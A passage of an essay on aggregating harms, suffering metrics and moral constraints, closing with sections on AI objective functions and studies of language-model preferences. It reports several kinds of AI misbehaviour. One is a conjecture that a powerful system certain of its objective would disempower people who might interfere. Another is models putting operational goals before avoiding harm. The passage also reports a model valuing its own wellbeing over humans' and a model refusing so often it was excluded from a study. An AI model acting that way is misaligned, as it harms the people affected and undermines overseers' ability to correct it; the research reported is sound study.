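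The wording of the question matters too. *Balancing small against large burdens* (Voorhoeve, 2018) reviews a 1996 survey with the same cyst and ten appendicitis patients, in which 42 students were asked how many cyst cures would produce as much benefit as curing the ten patients. Only about 40% said no number would. The two samples differ in other ways, but a survey of 827 Americans also found that people were much more likely to answer "no number" when asked what to choose than when asked which benefits were equal.

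A suffering metric ranks outcomes, so answers about benefits are the better test of it. Those answers suggest that many people would reject the choice that follows from the metric even though they accept its ranking, or at least don't clearly reject it.

People also have no general objection to counting victims. *Playing with Trolleys* reports that when subjects choose between saving more people and saving fewer, their firmest intuition is that adding up lives is permissible. It also finds that intuitions against killing one person to save several are less firm than most philosophers and psychologists assume.

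Most of this evidence comes from Britain and the United States, and Kneer and Viehoff warn against generalising from their American respondents to other societies. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) compares English and Chinese people. Its cases involve sacrificing one person's life or health to save five others from the same harm, so they don't test whether many minor harms can outweigh a death.

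### How much happiness makes up for suffering?

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 people, nearly all of them Americans recruited online. In three of these experiments, participants said what share of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence. The average answer depended on the description:

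| Happy people | Unhappy people | Happy share required |
|---|---|---|
| Feel as if they are falling in love | Feel as if they are being tortured | 76% |
| Best bliss imaginable (+100) | Worst suffering imaginable (−100) | 72% |
| Mildly happy (+1) | Mildly unhappy (−1) | 65% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy, with exactly equal intensity | 62% |

A classical utilitarian would accept anything over 50% in the last three rows, while a strict negative utilitarian would never accept a population containing unhappy people. The averages lie between these positions, but many participants gave near-classical answers. When the two feelings were equally intense, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%.

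The drop from 76% to 62% suggests that many people require extra happiness partly because they imagine torture as more intense than love. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports a much higher requirement on a different question. When people considered pushing a button to create a new world, they wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one.

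Yet the preference for avoiding suffering disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one person to an existing world. Participants judged that adding a blissful person was about as good as adding an extremely miserable person was bad. This symmetry may partly reflect the seven-point scale. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* argues that such ratings are meaningful only relative to the other cases a person has in mind, just as a dog can be big for a pet but not for a mammal. One step above the midpoint may therefore represent a different amount of value from one step below it.

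### Totals and averages

Most participants followed neither the total rule nor the average rule consistently. They preferred 100,000 people at +90 to 1,000 people at +100, which fits the total rule. But they preferred the 1,000 people at +100 to a billion people at +50, although people at +50 have good lives. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion involves lives much worse than +50, so participants would probably have rejected it too.

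When the same experiment used unhappy lives, participants had no preference on average between 1,000 people at −100 and a billion people at −50. The larger population has 500,000 times as much total suffering, so minimising the total would mean choosing the 1,000.

In another experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with those same people plus 1,000 more at −10, −50 or −90. They tended to judge the larger population better, even when the added people were at −90. Adding these people raises the average without relieving anyone. Philosophers usually treat this implication as a decisive objection to the average rule, so it is surprising that ordinary people would accept it.

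Many participants also contradicted themselves. When asked in general terms, participants on average said it was bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if those people were less unhappy than everyone else. In the unhappy version of the experiment, 35% gave that general answer but favoured the larger population in the specific cases.

Reinstein helped commission two expert evaluations of this research. Summarising them, he called the research a strong start but wanted follow-up studies before drawing confident conclusions about the general population. In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues excluded 159 of the 622 people recruited because they misunderstood what zero meant on the happiness scale.

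### Scope insensitivity

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to neglect the size of a problem when judging how much it matters. In a 1992 experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the groups offered roughly the same amount. People's reactions to a billion headaches may likewise depend little on the number of headaches.

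Economists who defend this kind of survey later objected that respondents had also read what share of the bird population was at risk. The shares were much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2%, so people who focused on them saw three small risks. Budgets also limit what people can offer, so someone who cares a hundred times as much about the larger number of birds may be unable to pay a hundred times as much.

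Focusing on the proportion of people saved can be a mistake. In a 2006 experiment that Caviola and colleagues describe, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. This preference weakened when they thought about it more carefully.

People respond to population size in some cases. Caviola and colleagues asked participants to choose between two equally happy civilisations, one ten times as large as the other. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but preferred one billion to ten billion. When everyone was unhappy, they preferred the smaller civilisation every time, and more strongly as the numbers grew. Worries about overcrowding may explain some of the difference, although the instructions ruled out overpopulation. A general inability to notice large numbers can't explain why participants became more concerned about size in one version and less in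 the other.

### The debunking argument

Nobody can imagine a billion headaches, let alone 3^^^3 dust specks. People who try may picture a crowded stadium, and a stadium full of headaches is plausibly less bad than a death. They may recoil from the claim that a billion headaches are worse than a death, but if they would recoil just as much however large the number was, their reaction is not evidence that the claim is false. This is a debunking argument, because it explains a judgement without giving any reason to trust it.

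The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll suggest part of the explanation. People may feel little difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88, so each additional life seems to matter less than the one before. Voorhoeve points out that this doesn't fully explain why people say that no number of cysts outweighs ten deaths. The felt importance of curing cysts would also need a ceiling lower than the felt importance of saving ten lives.

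There is little evidence of such a ceiling. Young children, and adults without formal education in some Amazonian tribes, place 3 halfway between 0 and 10 on a line, as if larger numbers were closer together. By about the age of ten, schoolchildren place it correctly. Even the untrained sense of number seems to be roughly logarithmic, and logarithms grow without limit. It is also unclear whether people value lives the way they place numbers on a line.

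Even if people's feelings do level off as the number of victims grows, that would not prove them wrong. Slovic and Västfjäll call the diminishing concern a mistake because every life is equally important, so saving a 101st person must add as much value as saving the third. Defenders of bounded aggregation deny that this follows. Calling the feeling an error assumes that equal harms add up at a constant rate, which is what the two sides disagree about.

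Voorhoeve's alternative explanation is that people reason in the way his rule describes. They consider one person at a time and ask whether that person could decently put their own cure before a stranger's life. For cysts the answer is no, however many people have them. On both explanations, the reaction doesn't depend on how many people would be cured. Debunkers consider this a defect, but if Voorhoeve is right, it may express respect for the person with the most to lose.

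He proposes two ways to test which explanation is correct. A person's choices can't form a cycle if every cure has a fixed felt value, but they might if people discard claims that are too weak, like the ship captain's choices among the three islands.

The other test is whether people's views about adding harms match their views about self-sacrifice. Kneer and Viehoff ran a version of it with 138 Americans, 66% of whom said that no number of severed fingers could outweigh a life. On Voorhoeve's account, these people should think that they must give up a finger to save a stranger. But about 41% of them thought their duty to rescue someone from a burning building did not extend to losing a finger. Among those who thought enough fingers could outweigh a life, the figure was about 60%. The difference is in the direction Voorhoeve would expect, but many people's answers don't fit his explanation.

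### Replies to the debunker

Some of the judgements don't require people to imagine large numbers. Kneer and Viehoff told 109 people about Sally, who has one dose of antidote and can reach only one of two women dying of snake bites. One woman's husband has a headache that will last half an hour, and Sally could cure it with an aspirin if she went to that woman. When this was the only difference between the options, 55% said that she should toss a coin. They thought an equal chance for each woman was more important than the headache. When the husband would otherwise have a mild headache every week for life, only 22% chose the coin. The case shows that people sometimes disregard small benefits when lives are at stake, but not that they would disregard any number of them.

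The disputed trade can also arise with fairly small numbers. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe a mild ailment that lasts for sixty years and reduces a person's quality of life by a thousandth. Under standard cost-effectiveness analysis, a thousand cases are as bad as the death of a healthy twenty-year-old who would otherwise live to eighty. Someone who objects to preventing slightly more than a thousand cases instead of the death may be rejecting the weight given to the ailment rather than the adding of harms across people. But a thousand people fit in a concert hall, so the objection does not come from confusion about an unimaginable number.

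The debunking argument also threatens the case for full aggregation. Bentham's Bulldog gets from boiling water to lukewarm water by comparing crowds that grow to 10^18,000 people. If people can't judge such crowds, they can't tell by intuition that each step makes things worse. A defender of aggregation can instead rely on general principles, such as transitivity, which don't require picturing a crowd. But those principles rest on intuition too, which was Gowder's objection to Yudkowsky.

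People can also understand a number without picturing it. Anyone can see that 10^18,000 is even, because it ends in a zero. Similarly, someone who says that no number of headaches can outweigh a death may be making a general claim meant to hold for every number, without having estimated how bad a billion headaches would be. This reply shows that such a claim can be reasonable, but not that survey respondents reached it by reasoning. When Caviola and colleagues asked participants to work out a population's total suffering by multiplying two numbers, only about a quarter got it right.

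### Reflective equilibrium

In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask whether a conflict between utilitarianism and an intuition is a problem with the theory or with the intuition. Many philosophers try to answer such questions using a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They start with judgements they hold confidently after careful thought and look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever has less support, then check whether the change creates new conflicts. They continue until their principles and judgements fit together.

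To overrule an intuition, a metric's defenders need reasons to think that the intuition is unreliable and that the metric's principles have better support. The judgement that adding people in misery can improve a world is a good candidate for revision, because many participants contradicted it when asked a general question. Comparing two averages is also easier than multiplying to find totals, which may have biased their answers. When Caviola and colleagues asked people to reflect instead of following their first reaction, the answers moved towards the total rule, although the shift for unhappy populations was not statistically significant. Miscalculation can't be the whole explanation, because in a related experiment the people who did the sums correctly still favoured better averages.

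The refusal to let headaches outweigh a death is harder to dismiss. It is common in several surveys, may be justified by respect for the person with the most at stake, and doesn't arise only when the numbers are too large to imagine. Kneer and Viehoff also found no link between "no number" answers and a person's education or preference for analytical thinking, though their sample was too small to rule one out. The case for following a metric over this intuition would be stronger if the intuition faded with careful reflection or practice with large numbers, or if it depended mainly on how the question was worded. There is some evidence that it depends on wording, because people answer differently when asked about choices than when asked about benefits.

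The intuition should overrule the metric only if it survives those tests and someone can state a principle that captures it without producing worse results elsewhere. Limited aggregation captures the intuition, but it can also rank options in a cycle and let a rejected option change which of the others is chosen. Two careful people might disagree about whether these results are less bad than trading a life for headaches, and reflective equilibrium doesn't guarantee that they will come to agree.

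Public bodies have to choose a rule despite such disagreement. The Dutch healthcare institute pays more for each QALY gained when the patient's condition is more severe. It gives no public money to conditions that reduce a person's health by less than a tenth of a QALY per year if the money could save lives instead. Luptakova and Voorhoeve think their survey gives this policy some democratic support, because public institutions act in people's name and need some public acceptance to be legitimate. But only a third of respondents gave answers that fit limited aggregation, so that support is fairly weak.

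## Can limits on action prevent abhorrent choices?

In surveys, people are more willing to say that enough minor ailments are as bad as several deaths than to choose treating the ailments over preventing the deaths. So they may often find the choice abhorrent rather than the ranking of outcomes behind it. In that case, an agent could keep a suffering metric and accept limits on what it may do to improve the score.

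### Omelas

In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child kept in a filthy room. If anyone rescued the child, the city's prosperity and joy would end that day. Most citizens come to accept this, but a few leave and never return.

Many readers sympathise with the people who leave, perhaps because these readers believe that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as deep as the child's. Mogensen, whose proof supports a view of that kind, doubts that it explains their sympathy. The child still suffers after the citizens leave, so leaving does not improve the outcome. Leaving makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong.

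Mogensen tests this by changing the story. The child now lives in a far-off country, and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery, but the citizens would destroy that happiness by rescuing her. He no longer feels that the city's joy is too little to justify leaving her there.

The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports the opposite. He was discussing an earlier version by William James, in which a utopia depends on one lost soul suffering in lonely torment at the edge of the universe. Mayerfeld says his intuition about such cases survives even if nobody uses the suffering as a means to the happiness. Two philosophers' reactions to slightly different stories are weak evidence of how other people would react. But a limit on action could satisfy only people who react as Mogensen does, because those who react as Mayerfeld does object to the outcome itself and would still object if nobody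 had done anything wrong.

### Removing options before choosing

A constraint can work as a filter. The agent first removes every option that involves, say, torturing or killing someone, then picks the remaining option with the lowest suffering score. A constraint against killing stops the surgeon in Transplant and the ruler who could painlessly end all human life.

Even full aggregation is compatible with limits on action. Tomlin points out that if we ought to cure a vast number of headaches rather than save one person, it doesn't follow that we may kill that person to cure the headaches. It also doesn't follow that the person must commit suicide or refuse rescue for the sake of the others.

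A constraint against killing or torturing doesn't help people whom the agent fails to rescue. Scanlon's worker, Jones, gets his electric shocks from fallen equipment, and Norcross's drowning baby fell into the pond by accident. An agent that obeys the constraint but otherwise adds up harms would still leave Jones there until the match ended, and would let the baby drown if that cured enough headaches. Anyone who finds those choices abhorrent has to change the measure or add a duty to rescue.

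Philosophers also disagree about which acts a constraint should forbid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes versions that forbid intending certain harms, causing them, or both. Another version forbids using people's bodies, labour or talents without their consent. All of them forbid the surgeon to kill the patient, because the surgeon would intend the death, cause it, and use the patient's organs without consent.

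A limit on using people and a limit on causing deaths can give different verdicts in cases about runaway trolleys. Suppose a bystander can turn a trolley away from five workers onto a side track, where it will kill one. The limit on using people allows this, because the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. Now suppose the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the one worker's body can stop the trolley. The same limit forbids turning it, because that would use the worker. A limit that forbids only causing deaths may still allow it, if redirecting an existing threat doesn't count as causing a death. An agent therefore needs a precise description of the forbidden acts.

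### Penalties and thresholds

If the constraint is included in the score as a finite penalty, enough minor harms can outweigh it. Suppose that killing someone painlessly adds a penalty of 1 million units, and that a mild headache still counts as 1. An optimiser would kill someone to prevent more than 1 million headaches, and a larger penalty would only raise that number. An infinite penalty can't be outweighed, but if every option carries some tiny chance of killing someone, every option has an infinite expected penalty and the optimiser can't rank them.

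A filter avoids this kind of trade because a forbidden option never gets a score. But it also forbids torturing one innocent person to find a hidden nuclear bomb that will otherwise kill a million. Some philosophers accept this, as Kant did in endorsing the saying "do justice though the world perish". Others prefer a threshold, which might forbid torturing someone to save two lives but allow it if it would save a thousand.

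It is hard to say why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred. Thresholds also create strange incentives, because if 999 people are in danger, an agent could endanger one more to reach the threshold and then save all thousand by killing an innocent person. Some philosophers let the threshold rise with the seriousness of the wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own acts, in which case the constraint would again amount to a penalty.

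A threshold can still differ from the million-unit penalty if it counts only harms serious enough to compare with the wrong. Preventing a thousand deaths could then justify a killing, but preventing headaches could not, no matter how many. This solution relies on limited aggregation, so it has the same problems with mixed groups and with three or more options.

### One killing to prevent two

Suppose two murderers are each about to kill someone, and an agent can stop them only by killing a bystander. An agent that minimises the number of killings, whoever commits them, will kill the bystander. Rawling's *Deontology* explains that a consequentialist who thinks intentional killing is bad may have to kill for this reason. An agent bound by a constraint against killing must spare the bystander and let the two murders happen. Critics call this the paradox of deontology and ask why, if killing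 is so terrible, the agent shouldn't choose the option with less of it.

A common answer is that constraints are relative to the agent. Each person must avoid killing, but nobody has to minimise killings in general. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* shows that this is incomplete, because it leaves open whether an agent may kill one person now to prevent itself from killing five others later. An agent that minimises its own killings would kill the one. The paper solves this by making constraints relative to time as well, so that the agent must avoid killing now even if it will kill more people later.

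Another answer is that wrongs done to different people don't add up, so two murders are not worse than one. This removes the paradox, but if wrongs don't add up across people, it is hard to see why harms should. And if harms don't add up, there is no reason to turn a trolley away from five people towards one.

Bruns (2021) argues that constraints give priority to people's moral standing over what might happen to them. Preventing more harm doesn't promote that standing, so refusing to kill one person to save several isn't irrational. Bruns acknowledges that constraints raise a second puzzle, because caring about anything except the number of victims can seem inappropriate when several people are about to die.

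The online essay *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* gives a newer version of the objection. It compares three outcomes:

1. Murderers kill five people.
2. An agent kills one person, which saves the five.
3. An agent kills one person to save the five, but the plan fails and all six die.

Once the agent has killed the one person, a decent observer should very strongly want the plan to work, because five lives depend on it. The second outcome, in which the plan works, is therefore much better than the third, in which it fails. But the essay argues that if the agent ought not to kill, the observer should prefer the first outcome, in which the agent refrains and the five are killed, to the second. The first would then have to be better than the third by more than five lives, although it involves only one fewer killing.

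Someone who defends limits on action can deny that observers should always want people to do what they ought to do. The person Norcross describes, who thinks it wrong to kill someone to cure headaches even though the outcome would be better, already denies this. The position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must sometimes hope that other people will break rules they ought to follow.

### When nobody is sure to die

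Absolute constraints have the same difficulty with risk as other views that give one kind of harm priority over any amount of another. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the example of making toast, which a constraint against any chance of killing forbids because the toaster has a chance on the order of one in billions of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Limiting the constraint to killings that are certain, or to risks above some threshold, faces the other problems that Huemer raises for such views.

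Restricting the constraint to intended harm seems to help. A driver may not know whether the trip will kill a pedestrian, but does know that he doesn't intend to kill one. Huemer replies that people can be wrong about their own intentions. A more serious problem is that they may not know whether the person they intend to harm is innocent. If it is wrong to harm the innocent intentionally but sometimes right to harm the guilty, someone who intends to punish a defendant still has to decide how likely innocence must be before punishment is forbidden.

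A constraint can also conflict with what everyone it protects would want. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* discusses a case in which three people are hidden in suitcases, two in a trolley's path and one on a bridge above it, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would kill the person inside but lower everyone's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. A constraint against killing seems to forbid the push, although everyone has reason to want it. One could make an exception for acts that improve everyone's prospects. But if someone first opened the suitcase on the bridge, the push would no longer improve that person's prospects and would become wrong, whoever was inside.

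### Lazar's proposals

Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, tries to extend limited aggregation to uncertain harms. His cases are about whom to help, but they raise the same question of when a grave harm that may never happen should take priority over trivial ones. He looks for a rule with four features:

- When people face similar harms, enough small risks outweigh one large risk.
- No number of headaches outweighs one person's high risk of death.
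- Enough headaches do outweigh a very low risk of death.
- A long series of very low risks can be permissible for the sake of small benefits, even if somebody will almost certainly die in the end.

Averaging over the possible outcomes fails the second test. Suppose Xavier has a 99% chance of dying without treatment, and there is a 10% chance that a billion other people will get headaches. Saving Xavier is worth 1 million units and curing a headache is worth 1, but headaches count for nothing in any outcome where he is dying. The expected values are:

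E(treat Xavier) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

E(treat the others) = 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

The average favours curing the headaches even though Xavier is almost certain to die. Within each outcome, the rule gives headaches no weight when a life is at stake, but averaging lets the headaches in one outcome outweigh the death in another.

Judging actions only by people's prospects fails the first test, as in the choice between Ted and the 800 New Yorkers. If we instead judge actions only by the harms people end up suffering, we fail the fourth test, because we would have to forbid planting trees along highways for their looks, since over the years a driver will probably die by hitting one.

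Lazar compares each person's risk with the harms that others can expect to suffer, and asks whether the person would have to accept that risk to prevent those harms. Nobody has to accept a 90% risk of death to prevent headaches, so a person facing that risk has a claim to help that no number of headaches can outweigh. But Lazar thinks a person would have to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to prevent 9 million expected headaches, so a person facing that smaller risk has no such claim.

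The first version of this proposal is wasteful. If nobody has to accept a 50% risk of death to prevent fewer than 100 expected deaths, the agent could protect one person from that risk while allowing 99 expected deaths. In the version Lazar prefers, a claim also fails if relevant harms to other people outweigh it by any amount. If no claims remain, the agent may choose the option with the best expected wellbeing. This version satisfies all four conditions.

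Lazar accepts that his rule treats known and unknown victims differently. If a known person will die unless a multitude get headaches, the agent must save that person. If the victim will be one unknown person out of a billion, the agent may prevent the headaches instead. He defends this by arguing that claims are about treating people with respect, which depends on what the agent knows. Francis's proposal has a similar result in the case of the random Californian. Lazar suggests that people who reject this distinction should judge by the harms people end up suffering. They would then have to explain why a series of small risks can be permissible when a single act with the same total risk isn't.

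The preferred rule doesn't settle what to do about tiny chances of vast suffering. Suppose an agent can either rescue 1,000 people from certain torture or remove a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that 10³⁰ others suffer the same torture. If a person would have to accept torture to prevent ten billion expected cases of it, none of the thousand has a claim. The agent may then decide by expected wellbeing and leave them to be tortured. A separate constraint could forbid the agent to torture them, but wouldn't require it to rescue them.

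### Accepting a good enough outcome

Satisficing means accepting any outcome that is good enough instead of always choosing the best. In the original choice between one person's agony and a 10% chance of 20,000 headaches, an agent that accepts anything below 3,000 expected units may take either option, so satisficing does not rule out the agony. If the crowd at risk doubles to 40,000 people, the expected total for the headaches rises to 4,000 units, which is over the limit, so the agent has to choose the agony.

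The main objection to satisficing, from the philosopher Ben Bradley, is that it allows an agent to prevent good outcomes for no reason. If the limit is 3,000 units and an hour of agony counts as 1,000, an agent that could prevent all suffering without sacrificing anything is allowed to put someone through more than two hours of agony instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it is unclear how to set the limit without being arbitrary.

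A satisficer could avoid Bradley's objection by accepting a worse outcome only for a good reason, such as when a better one would require a great sacrifice or a forbidden act. That rules out gratuitous cruelty, but then the reasons, rather than the 3,000-unit limit, mostly determine what the agent may do.

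## What happens when an AI system is given such a measure as its target?

Most machine learning systems have an objective function, a formula for scoring outcomes that the system maximizes or minimizes. Eckersley argues that the impossibility theorems about ranking populations apply to any of these systems that makes high-stakes decisions about people. His examples include software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests, algorithms that assess the risk a defendant poses, and autonomous weapons. He is less worried about self-driving cars, because a car that could predict a trolley problem accurately could nearly always have avoided it.

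A strict objective function ranks all outcomes by a single score, so any formula the designers choose will violate at least one of the conditions in Arrhenius's theorems. When it can, the system may then act on a ranking that violates one of them.

### Ways round the theorems

Eckersley argues that the same tensions already arise even if today's systems make only small decisions, and that a chain of such decisions can have large effects. Human supervisors don't fully solve the problem, since they often overlook important principles and may not question a tool's advice.

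Designers could instead train a neural network to predict how people compare pairs of outcomes, and use its predictions as the system's objective. But the theorems still apply if the network produces a single ranking. Someone who judges each step of Arrhenius's four-condition proof separately may well accept them all, and no scoring function can match all those answers. The trained network will then depart from at least one of them, possibly without anyone having decided which.

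Another response is to combine rival theories, for example by adding total welfare to a multiple of average welfare. If the multiple is 10 billion, the two parts count equally in a population of 10 billion, but the total counts a thousand times as much as the average in a population of 10 trillion. Ten billion people at +90 score 1.8 trillion under this formula, while 20 trillion people at +0.1 score slightly over 2 trillion, so the formula still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

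Finally, designers could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as many philosophers do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a system while people disagree so much about which to accept. The later joint statement by 29 researchers makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to defend but doesn't entitle designers to impose it on people who reject it.

### Leaving some comparisons open

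Eckersley prefers to make the objective itself uncertain. One way is to use a partial ordering, which can leave two outcomes unranked without treating them as equally good.

The comparisons in the four-condition proof form a circle, and the system must leave at least two of them undecided. If only one were undecided, the others would form a chain linking the two options it compares, and transitivity would determine their ranking.

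The other way is to give a probability that one outcome is better than another. If some complete ranking is correct but nobody knows which, the probabilities that it violates each of the four conditions must add up to at least 100%, because every possible ranking violates at least one. At least one of these probabilities must therefore be 25% or more. With a circle of n comparisons, at least one must be 1/n or more. A system that gave each of the four conditions a 90% probability of holding would be inconsistent, because the probabilities of violation would add up to only 40%.

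These results show how much uncertainty is needed to avoid contradiction, but they don't show that uncertainty is better than accepting an unwelcome conclusion. Someone who is certain that the quality condition is false also meets the 25% minimum.

### Acting when no option is better

When a system can't rank its options, Eckersley says it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He considers none of these responses ideal. In a hospital, doing nothing may be worse than either of two treatments that the system can't compare, and the doctor it asks may be unable to rank them either.

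Choosing at random can also leave a system worse off by its own standards. Suppose A-plus is slightly better than A, but neither can be compared with B. A system might trade A-plus for B, and later B for A. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a rule for making choices over time that protects agents with incomplete preferences from being exploited in this way.

Probabilities make it easier for a system to act. It could choose the option most likely to be best if that option leads the next by, say, 20 percentage points, and otherwise ask for supervision. It could also choose at random among the options that are reasonably likely to be best. It would then sometimes violate each condition, but would not systematically sacrifice one objective to the others.

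Asking people works only if the system handles their responses properly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that trainers usually make people choose between two answers even when those people find the answers incomparable. A person who is torn may choose differently on different days and so appear irrational to the system. Benavoli and colleagues prove, in their model, that a system will keep deferring to a person who isn't fully rational only if it represents its own uncertainty about what that person wants.

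Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful system that is certain of its open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower people, because they might interfere. A system that minimised suffering and was certain of its measure would therefore have a reason to disempower anyone who objected to ending all life. His second conjecture is that a system that is uncertain of its objective will leave other agents alone unless they are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and the second is open to doubt, because an uncertain system might still seek power that would help with almost any objective.

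### Why stronger search widens the gap

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of teachers who concentrate on raising exam scores instead of improving students' understanding.

The effect doesn't require anyone to cheat. Suppose each option has a true benefit, meaning the reduction in suffering that people would endorse on reflection, and the metric's score is that benefit plus an error. The option with the highest score is likely to have both a large benefit and an error in its favour. If benefits and errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 10 and 5, the top option has these average values:

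| Options searched | Score | True benefit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 22 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 43 | 34 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 54 | 43 | 11 |

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, give a formula for the share of a very high score that is real when both quantities are normally distributed:

share = (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

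Here a is the variance of the true benefit, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance. In the example, the share is 100 ÷ 125, or 80%. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the true benefit keeps rising even as the error grows.

Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose a metric based on reported pain is accurate for 999 options in 1,000. The other is a drug that leaves patients in agony but unable to report it, so it gets a perfect score. A search through 10 options has about a 1% chance of including such a drug. A search through 10,000 is almost certain to include one, and the optimiser will choose it. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case where errors can be extreme and the largest tend to occur when the true benefit is low. They prove that the expected true benefit then falls towards zero, its minimum, as the required score rises.

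Better data can reduce these errors, but it would not remove the conflicts in earlier sections, where the optimiser measured suffering correctly. Calling every gap between score and judgement an error in the metric assumes that the judgement is right. A defender of full aggregation could say that a strong search finds the options our intuitions are most wrong about. Whichever is wrong, the search makes unusual cases more important, because the metric and intuition are most likely to disagree about options with extreme scores.

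### What language models prefer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text and then from human feedback. Nobody gives them an explicit table of what lives are worth, but researchers have tried to infer one from the models' choices.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and used the choices to fit a score to each outcome. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When asked open-ended questions, these models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

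The scores also implied exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these rates by fitting curves on which value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. On such a curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step adds ten times as many lives. The value implied by the models' choices was therefore not proportional to the number of lives, even within one country.

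*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether the national ranking came from forcing the model to choose. On a scale without a neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When the researchers added "no preference", it chose that answer for every pair of the 11 countries. They averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, so this doesn't directly test the ten-to-one figure. The model may also have learned to give the neutral answer because people approve of it.

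Other researchers question whether the preferences are coherent. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models compare them with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 kept the right order in 25% to 54% of comparisons without step-by-step reasoning, and in 58% to 74% with it. The test is strict because a single small dip counts as failure. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports a similar problem with models' dollar valuations of flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

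Even a coherent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings that predicted 94.4% of seven models' further choices. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time. However, promising a harmful outcome did make the work worse.

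Models also don't reliably minimise total harm. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten fairly small models 90 moral dilemmas. By default, nine of the models put avoiding direct harm to a person before reducing total harm. All ten responded to explicit instructions about priorities, though not always consistently. *ManagerBench* (2025) found that when avoiding harm conflicted with an operational goal, many models often put the goal first, even when people considered the harm severe. So a model's default of avoiding direct harm may not protect people once an operator gives it a target.

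### Attitudes to risk

A strict minimiser of expected suffering is neutral about risk, because only the average counts. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured how close models come to risk neutrality, using gains instead of harms. They offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, and varied the sure amount to find where each model switched. For an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which averages 10 tokens, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. GPT-5.6's result counts as neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens.

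Most of the newer models stayed close to risk-neutral in realistic stories about medical, farming and other decisions, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen. In one story, an AI system could choose either a fixed share of decisions to make without human review or a gamble with a higher average share. Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the average and took the gamble. Opus 5 chose the fixed share and explained that expected autonomy was the wrong thing to optimise. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis.

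Among answers that chose the higher average, the share that didn't engage with the story at all also rose with newer models, from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A suffering metric similarly leaves out everything except its own terms. With money at stake, however, GPT-5.6 was neutral about risk when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but when the average was $10 million, it would accept about 8% less for certain. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) had earlier found that the wording of a choice affects models much as it affects people, by an amount that varies with the scenario.

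All the gambles in Mikaelson and colleagues' study had even odds, so they provide no evidence about whether models are fanatical about tiny probabilities.

### Are present models optimisers?

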